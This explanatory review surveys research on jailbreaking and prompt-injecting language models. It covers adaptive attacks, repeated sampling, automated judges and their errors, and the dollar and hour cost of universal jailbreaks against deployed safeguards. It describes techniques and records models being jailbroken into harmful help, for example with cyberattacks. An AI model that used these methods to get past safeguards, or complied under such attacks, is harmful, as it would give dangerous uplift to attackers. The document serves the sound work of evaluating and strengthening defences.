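*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, measures what attackers gain from feedback. It tests Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as attacker and defender in every combination. The 21 scenarios include attempts to make a model reveal a password or approve a paper based on forged reviews. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept the history of every round, while the defender started each round without it.

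Across 945 contests, the first attempt never worked against Claude or GPT and worked 1.0% of the time against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, attackers had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini. (An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The success rate was still rising when the contests ended.

Some of this increase could come from repetition alone. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time, which is close to the result for Gemini. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on three scenarios, in which all attackers had 15 attempts but only some could see their earlier ones. Those who could won 13 of 36 contests and the others won none, which suggests that, at least in those scenarios, the attackers succeeded by learning from the defender.

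In another small test, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 when it did. A service that lets people freely open new conversations gives attackers the easier case, a defender with no memory of their earlier attempts.

Jain and colleagues also replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally worked against, but in only 12% of trials on the other models. This helps explain why defences look strong when tested against a fixed list of attacks. Such a list usually consists of attacks that worked on an earlier model, and most of them may fail on a new model that has different but equally serious weaknesses.

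The averages also hide large differences between scenarios. In a follow-up with 60 contests per model, attackers obtained the password from Claude 38 times and from Gemini 12 times. With the forged reviews, they beat Gemini 47 times and never beat Claude. Most of the original pairings had only five contests per scenario, so a zero in one of them is weak evidence. The attacking models may also have refused to try some strategies that a person would have used.

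### When an adaptive attack fails

Nasr and colleagues write that evaluators can't prove that a defence is robust; they can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Kaur's formula implies that such a failure is strong evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have broken a weak defence.

Two papers from 2026 that used the same attack program, PISmith, show the difference. In *RAISED*, a paper on a defence against prompt injection, PISmith's score stayed at zero against most combinations of model and defence. The program had no partial successes to build on, so its attacks never really improved. *RAISED* therefore says that the failed run is not evidence of robustness, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

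PISmith worked much better in *SecOPD* (2026). It succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign, but on only 9.0% against the new SecOPD defence. The Meta-SecAlign result shows that PISmith can break this general kind of defence, which makes its low success rate against SecOPD more informative. A simpler adaptive attack had succeeded on only 5.5% of examples against Meta-SecAlign, so an attack that a paper calls adaptive is not necessarily a strong test.

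*SecPO* (2026) uses adversarial training, the method that held up best in 2018. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for Meta-SecAlign, and it lost no usefulness on standard tests. This result and SecOPD's are encouraging, but both come from the defences' own designers. Nearly all of the 13 image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' adaptive tests.

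Independent retesting is difficult because researchers often withhold their attack code to prevent misuse. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found only one open-source adaptive attack that they could rerun on new models, and it broke 2 of 80 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash. They built a stronger one, in which 16 AI agents share notes and have 320 attempts between them. The goal was to make a target AI agent, with its external defences switched off, take a harmless action that the user had not asked for.

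The results depended heavily on which model did the attacking, and a developer who tested Gemini 4 Argon only against weaker attackers could have reported an almost perfect score. Argon resisted weaker Gemini models in all or nearly all of the 100 scenarios after 150 attempts. When it attacked itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and 66 after 320.

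## Why attack results from different studies are hard to compare

Kurakin and colleagues changed only the attack budget between their two tests of Gemini 4 Argon attacking itself. Separate studies usually also use different harmful requests, attack settings and scoring, so a gap between their success rates may have little to do with the models or the attacks.

Three papers from early 2025 argue that attack results from different studies are hard to compare. One of them, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares language models with the image classifiers studied in earlier research. In that research, an attacker could typically change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Text has no agreed limit of this kind and no formal definition of harm. For example, a model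 asked to repeat a harmful passage will produce harmful text, but this reveals no new weakness. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so a team that repeats an experiment may be testing a different system.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, reach a similar diagnosis and propose simpler test problems. Both papers argue their case without measuring the errors. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, did measure several of them. (Four of the six people who wrote that paper also worked on Schwinn's, so the two are not independent witnesses.)

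### One attack result, step by step

Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the 2023 suffix search, on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. With their reference settings, the attack succeeded on 77% of the first 100 requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark.

The first source of error is the choice of requests. Most public collections contain 100 to 500, and some studies use as few as 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A similar calculation for 77 successes out of 100 gives roughly 68% to 85%. That range is still too narrow, because the calculation treats the requests as a random sample of everything an attacker might want.

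Some of the requests may not be harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

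Differences in attack settings can also make results hard to compare. Beyer and colleagues changed one detail of their GCG run at a time, and a careful researcher might have used any of these versions.

| Version | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Reference settings | 77% |
| Hugging Face's template for conversations instead of Meta's | 85% |
| Looser filter on the characters and tokens allowed, from a public GCG program | 78% |
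| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model parameters stored less precisely | 71% |
| No system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | 47% |

Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, since GCG picks its candidate token swaps partly at random. The gap in the last row is harder to attribute to chance, and so is the effect of a mistake that Beyer and colleagues reproduced on Llama-2-7B. That model starts every answer with an invisible space token. GCG succeeded on 91% of requests within 250 steps when the attack's target text included the token, but only 63% when it was left out. A researcher who left it out would get no error message and would report the model as safer than it is.

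The third step is to sample answers from the model. Researchers commonly take the single most likely answer, although deployed chatbots choose their words partly at random. Chouldechova and colleagues tested how this choice affects the results by sampling from two Llama 2 models at different temperatures (a higher temperature makes unlikely words more common). The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and a small chance is enough over 49 tries.

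Repetition alone can rival a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

### How often the judge is wrong

The last step is to decide which answers count as harmful. Human grading is slow and expensive, so most studies use an automated judge, either a classifier trained for the task or a general chat model with grading instructions.

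The judge can decide which of two models looks safer. Beyer and colleagues re-examined published results for OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of a chart, an automated judge had scored o1 as safe on 87.5% of requests and Claude on 78.9%, a gap that chance would produce about 0.4% of the time. When people checked the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, which is well within chance. The judge had been harsher on Claude than on o1. (The original paper's broader conclusions also rested on larger internal tests, and Beyer and colleagues do not dispute them.)

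They also compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million answers from 10 attacks and 25 models. One judge was stricter, as they had expected. The gap between the two varied with the attack and the model, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so no single factor would convert one judge's success rates into the other's.

Someone has to label answers by hand to find out which judge is right. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three chat models raised few false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. These figures imply that the classifier flagged about 17% more answers as harmful than the human labellers did, while the least sensitive chat model flagged only about 7%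 as many as the labellers.

Answers produced under attack are harder to judge than other answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on the output of four open-weight models under five attack methods. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, four automated judges did only slightly better than chance on average. A majority vote would not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges agreed on the wrong verdict.

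The people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases and does not show that judges are wrong about half of all answers. Doubtful cases matter most for attacks that make many attempts, because false alarms add up. Best-of-N, which can send 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate in one of the study's comparisons, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. This correction is rough, because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have at least one real success than a request with only one, so the researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

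Rando and colleagues also point out that a developer testing a defence could use the judge itself as a filter and block every answer it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed harmful answers.

### An answer that complies may not help

A model can agree to a harmful request and then get the answer wrong. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. Even the human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated compliance rather than accuracy, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful.

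Checking whether a bomb recipe works takes expertise, and few researchers would want to test one. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using harmless questions with known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse maths or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked whether the answers were right. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals. To exclude problems that the rewording had spoiled, they replaced the dangerous items with things like unicorns and kept only the problems that the model still solved.

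They define the jailbreak tax as

(B − J) / B,

where B is the original model's accuracy, and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it did not refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, had a small tax. Methods in which a second model rewords the request had a tax of up to 92% on maths. At that rate, a model that had solved 90 problems out of 100 would solve about 7, yet a count of non-refusals would call the attack a success.

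A count of compliant answers therefore overstates the danger, but by less for stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average capability loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Even a correct answer may be of little use to an attacker who could have found it with a web search. Success rates don't measure the difference a model makes, which researchers call uplift, because they include no comparison with the attacker's other tools.

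### Three success rates from one set of logs

Even with a perfect judge, the same attempts can produce very different success rates. In this invented example, a tester tries each of four jailbreak templates (A to D) five times on each of ten harmful goals, for 200 attempts in total. The table shows how many of each five attempts worked.

| Goal | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
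| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

- **Per attempt:** 20 of the 200 attempts worked, so the success rate is 10%.
- **Best of five attempts:** There are 40 combinations of goal and template, and 12 of them worked at least once in five tries, so the success rate is 30%.
- **Per harmful goal:** Seven of the ten goals gave way to at least one attempt, so the success rate is 70%.

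All three are correct, and a paper could call any of them the attack success rate. A fourth paper might report only the best template, B, which worked in 9 of 50 attempts (18%). Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use the same label, "Top-1", for different calculations.

The per-goal rate matters most when an attacker can keep trying, and the per-attempt rate when a few failures will get the attacker's account banned. None of these rates accounts for how serious each success was or how many hours or how much money the attacker spent, which some evaluators measure instead.

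An imperfect judge also distorts the per-attempt and per-goal rates by different amounts. Suppose the judge catches every real success but also counts 1% of failed attempts as successes. On average, this raises the per-attempt rate of 10% by 0.9 percentage points. It raises the per-goal rate by about 5.5 points, because each of the three unbroken goals had 20 failed attempts and so has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

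### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of two attack success rates sound. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

In one published comparison that fails the first condition, GCG had a success rate of 31% on a Llama 2 model, and a newer method, Generation Exploitation, had a rate of 89%. For each request, GCG got one answer, using the last suffix it found. Generation Exploitation got 392 answers, eight from each of 49 sampling settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with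 three-year survival on another. The newer method may still be better, but this comparison can't show it. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using suffixes from earlier in its search.

The second condition can fail even if both studies use the same judge. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge flags, and f the share of failures that it flags by mistake. With one answer per goal, the expected reported rate is

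tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the expected reported rates are 46% and 60%. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (t = 0.76) and 16% of failed ones (f = 0.16) as successes. On the second, it counts 90% (t = 0.90) and 30% (f = 0.30). The reported rates differ despite equal accuracy because the judge misses more successes on the first model and raises more false alarms on the second.

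If an evaluator knows t and f for each model, the formula can be solved for α:

α = (reported rate − f) / (t − f).

This gives 50% for both models. It needs hand-labelled answers for each model and each attack, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that studies rarely report judge errors in that much detail. They also cite a case where the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. One attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

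These conditions apply only to comparisons. One checked success is still enough to prove a weakness.

### Should researchers study simpler problems?

Schwinn and colleagues would remove much of this uncertainty by changing the task. They suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular hidden input, then having the attacker try to get the key. A solution certainly exists, as in the known-answer tests of 2023, and a simple text comparison shows whether the attacker got the key. Another proposal is to test whether attacks can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Researchers could then tell whether a new attack is a better search method, and later teams could build on the result.

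Rando and colleagues also favour narrow, formal problems for scientific work, arguing that if researchers can't make progress on those, there is little hope for the broader ones. They still value less precise demonstrations that a deployed system can cause harm, but ask researchers to state which kind of work they are doing.

The main objection to simplified tasks, which Schwinn and colleagues raise themselves, is that progress on them may not carry over to real attacks. Image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes could still fail when the colours or weather in a picture changed. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. A commercial service also has filters and account monitoring, which a test on a single model leaves out. Models also improve so quickly that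 a solution to today's simplified problem may soon be obsolete.

Beyer and colleagues consider a different objection, that the noise may matter less than it seems. A small test can be enough when an effect is large, and image generation advanced quickly despite poor standard metrics. The first point holds for many results on adaptive attacks, since no plausible error in judging or sampling would explain a rise from 1% to 99%. But it helps much less when a developer is choosing between two defences with success rates of 9% and 15%.

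The history of image classifiers partly supports the case for simple problems. Rando and colleagues concede that even resistance to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. But because the rules were clear, researchers could show that particular defences had failed and that adversarial training held up better. The evidence for language models is mixed. In the *Claudini* experiments, good performance on a simple task generally carried over to a realistic one, but not for the program with the best score.

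## The hours and money needed to break deployed safeguards

Adaptive attackers broke all twelve of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, so it is often more useful for a developer to know how much effort a break takes than to know that one exists. It could take an amateur ten minutes or a specialist several weeks. Since 2025, AI companies, the UK government and the non-profit FAR.AI have tried to measure this effort in hours or dollars. They mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, because someone trying to build a weapon would need many answers.

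### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

In early 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study of a defence with the same name. They wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. A language model used the list to write examples of each kind, which they used to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can cut the answer off partway.

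Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype safeguard and offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break it. The full prize required detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, all obtained with one method. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody met that requirement. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the result applies to a system that was impractical to deploy.

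The second version was more practical. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, of which 86% worked without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The prompts were not adapted to the classifiers, so the 4.4% is weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed.

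For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations and spent roughly 3,700 hours. Four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

This does not show that the public version was weaker than the prototype. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, at a rate of one per 3,700 hours of work, a 3,000-hour contest would produce none about 44% of the time. One success is also too few to estimate the rate precisely. At 95% confidence, it could be anywhere from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours, and that range does not account for differences in skill between participants.

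Anthropic deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first system evaluated the model's answers in isolation, and some attacks produced answers that looked harmless out of context. The new system evaluates the whole exchange. It runs a lightweight check on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. Part of the system uses the model's internal activity as well as its text. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the full exchange classifier on all traffic, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

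Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the successor and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks were still as easy to find as in the public trial, 1,700 hours of testing would find none about 63% of the time. The tests therefore establish that the successor is much cheaper to run and interferes less with ordinary use, but they are only mild evidence that it is harder to break.

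### From ten minutes to seven hours

Those totals combine the work of many people with very different skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, instead records how long its own specialists need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the expert effort required rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. That comparison covers only biological misuse. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

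In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said that the older of two models took about 10 minutes to break and the newer one took more than seven hours. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes measure the time needed to apply an existing method, while the seven hours probably include the work of developing one. If no public attack had worked on the older model, the ratio might have been far smaller. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

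On one model, the team needed about five hours to break the safeguards against a narrow set of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from roughly 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes these gaps to how much each company had invested in protecting a particular area, and thinks that being smarter does not in itself make a model much harder to break. In data from a contest that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. That fits his explanation, but it doesn't show that investment accounts for the other 90%.

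It is unclear whether the times have kept rising. AISI needed six hours of expert work in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to the news article *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. That is close to the seven hours needed in 2025, but the earlier figure was for biology safeguards. Davies says the team has built more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so the safeguards could have improved even if the hours stayed the same.

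These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's either, because a specialist team's seven hours and a crowd's 3,700 hours could reflect defences of similar strength. AISI also worked with Anthropic on its classifiers and found several attacks, and the two then fixed the vulnerabilities together.

### How FAR.AI searched

Another team can't easily repeat a measurement that depends on AISI's staff. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, replaces the experts with an automated search and measures how much the search costs. The attacker in its threat model has ordinary paid access to a company's model and a copy of FAR.AI's tools. The attacker sends a message, sometimes with follow-up messages written in advance, and reads the reply, but never revises an attack in response to what the model does. The models are tested as chatbots, not as agents.

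Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 components: 23 ways of presenting a request, 21 additions, 17 ways of transforming the text or turning it into an image or other medium, and 6 follow-ups. Most of the components came from papers, code repositories and online forums. The team rewrote many of them because companies tend to block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak but not its underlying idea.

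There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical requests whose content is dangerous whatever reason the user gives, and the rest were less technical and made with obvious ill intent.

Testing 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have been too expensive, so each attack had to pass three rounds in a given domain:

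1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least 12 of 24 new ones.
3. It finally had to work on at least 54 of the domain's 72 requests, which is the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak.

The first round loses few good attacks. One with a true success rate of 75% would pass it about 97% of the time.

The automated judge probably causes a larger undercount. An attack counted as successful only if three automated graders agreed that the answer was compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. When the team checked the graders against human labels on 600 answers, they had passed 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. In biology they missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and would not count as universal.

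The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, an earlier model. Strong jailbreaks presumably draw out fuller answers, which the graders recognise more often. Still, the leaderboard's counts are probably too low, and a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed 11.4%.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

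FAR.AI's best-known figures are average costs per universal jailbreak. For each model, the team divided what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The average was about $58 for Grok 4.5, with 63 found, and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 18 found. These figures imply total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten variations on one idea are worth less than ten different ideas. Timm and colleagues therefore also calculate what someone would expect to spend who tries attacks in random order, gives each a quick test, confirms the promising ones, and stops at the first that works:

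cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / G) × r

- c is the average price of one attempt.
- The square brackets give the average number of attempts per attack. Every attack gets a quick test on 8 requests, and a share s of them passes and goes on to a full test on 103.
- N is the number of attacks in the pool, and G is the number expected to pass both tests, so N / G is how many the attacker must work through.
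- r corrects for duplication. It is 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common, and rises as they become more alike.

The sample size of 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation for distinguishing an 85% success rate from a 75% one. With that sample, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an attack that succeeds 75% of the time and an 80% chance of accepting one that succeeds 85% of the time.

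In an invented example, an attempt costs 5 cents, one attack in ten passes the quick test, and 50 attacks in a pool of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per attack and tries 20 attacks, which costs $17.50. If the successful attacks overlap enough that r is 2, the cost doubles to $35.

The table gives the results of this calculation for the two models that broke. It also shows the share of the harmful requests, sent without a jailbreak, that the company's system blocked before the model began to answer. These shares are averages over the two sets of requests.

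| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | none found | 82% | none found | 99% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% |

Biology was the only domain in which both systems blocked most requests outright, and the only one in which the search found no jailbreak for either. This fits Davies's view that robustness follows investment. But outright blocking can't be the whole explanation. Claude Fable 5's system blocked 100% of requests in every domain, while OpenAI's blocked only about 1% of the chemical requests sent to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the search still found no chemical jailbreak for Sol.

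The choice of formula can change which domain looks cheapest to break. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives cyber as Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains that broke. The $24 appears to come from the simple division, which ignores duplication. The order of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of the longer formula, Grok was always the cheapest to break, with Gemini next.

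Both calculations are only rough guides to what a real attacker would spend. They leave out the cost of building the tools and of getting new accounts when a company bans the old ones. But a skilled attacker would waste far fewer attempts, as the much higher counts from FAR.AI's experienced red-teamer show. The red-teamer mostly exploited the same weak domains that the random search had exposed.

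### Why $14,000 is not the price of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol

The searches against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, so G is zero, and dividing by it would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues therefore replace G with 3, the 95% upper confidence limit on the expected number of successes when a search of any size has none. They report that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200.

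Since N is the size of the pool and G is fixed at 3, this minimum grows in proportion to the number of failed attacks FAR.AI tried. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random attacks without success instead of 1,000, the minimum would have doubled. With 100 attacks, it would have been about $1,400. The models would have been just as secure in either case.

The $14,200 figure is hard to interpret, even as a minimum. According to the formula, it should depend on each model's prices and be much lower for an attacker who begins with a quick test than for one who gives every attack the full test. Yet the paper lists the same figure for both kinds of attacker and for all four models wherever the search found nothing, including Grok and Gemini in biology, without explaining why. The comparison of $58 with more than $14,000 also mixes two methods, since the first figure comes from simple division and the second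 from the longer formula. Using the longer formula for both still leaves a very large gap between Grok and the two unbroken models, at least 69-fold to 139-fold depending on the domain.

Other attackers have also broken GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (3 August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that the most recent universal jailbreak of a leading model got it to help with cyberattacks. (Adam Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and co-wrote the leaderboard's methods paper.) They do not date the jailbreak, but a matching finding appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated 9 July 2026, four days before the start of the week in which FAR.AI tested the model.

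According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them, with no apparent loss of the model's skill. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

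So FAR.AI's search failed on a model that specialists had repeatedly broken, probably with less than $14,200 worth of work. At an assumed $300 an hour, $14,200 would buy 47 hours of a specialist's time. Unlike a criminal, AISI could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider would need longer, but the published results do not show how much.

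OpenAI spent much more on automated search. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour.

OpenAI then used CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities, to test whether the model remained useful under the best jailbreak from this search. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. This is better evidence than a count of compliant answers because it measures work that an attacker would want done. But the final result of zero applies to one attack that OpenAI had already studied, and AISI's results show that others remained to be found.

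Cyber may have been the weak point because OpenAI's monitors catch fewer of the dangerous cases there. In OpenAI's own tests on deliberately difficult conversations, they caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Much hacking work is also legitimate security work, so stricter blocking hinders honest users too. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' did, and that they can inconvenience people with harmless requests.

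### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the first version of the standard, a model must not reliably give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks under any known or easily discovered attack of the listed kinds, used alone or in combination. Timm and colleagues recommend meeting it with several layers of protection, including filters on prompts and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity, and training that stops a user's message from overriding the developer's instructions. Some companies already use such measures.

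Failing the standard shows that a model has weaknesses other companies have learned to close, but passing it shows much less. Gleave says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest one possible. A developer could train a model on these particular combinations and pass without making it much safer against an attacker who adapts. Because the leaderboard counts only universal jailbreaks, it would also miss a narrower one, such as the alleged cyber jailbreak that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

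The leaderboard's most serious omission is that it does not test harmless requests. A model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score for chemical weapons. Anthropic reported the share of ordinary traffic that its classifiers refused. Without a similar figure for the two unbroken models, readers cannot tell how much the models' resistance to attack reduced their usefulness.

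FAR.AI argues for a common standard because an attacker refused by one model can try another. An attacker who can switch needs only enough time and money to break whichever adequate model is easiest to break. In July 2026, further work on Claude's safeguards would not have increased the time or money needed by an attacker who was satisfied with Grok's answers. It is uncertain how many attackers would be satisfied, because FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct. Timm and colleagues reply that stronger models lose little of their ability when jailbroken. They cite measurements by Zhu and colleagues that support this for Claude models, but Grok may differ.

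Waiting for newer models may not solve the problem. Grok 4.5 had none of Grok 4.3's universal biology jailbreaks, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

### Breaks per attempt and refusal scores

Two other public rankings cover newer models, but they do not measure the cost of a universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, using jailbreaks of one or several messages. In November 2026 it listed these results:

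| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker seeking biological help would have a 50% chance of at least one break after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. This doesn't show that these models are easier to break than GPT-5.6 Sol was in FAR.AI's results, because a break here need not be repeatable. A model could fail occasionally on many different attacks even if no single attack works on three-quarters of requests. Converting these per-attempt success rates into hours or dollars would also require knowing how much time and money each attempt takes and how soon the attacker would lose the account.

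Gray Swan also runs public contests, which bring in people who adapt their attacks. In its November 2026 contest, participants broke all 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. A low success rate partly reflects how many beginners took part, as it did in the prompt-injection contest that Nasr and colleagues ran.

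Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index includes harmless requests. Artificial Analysis introduced the index on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Four of its five tests are adapted from public evaluations. The fifth checks whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used, and Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques later.

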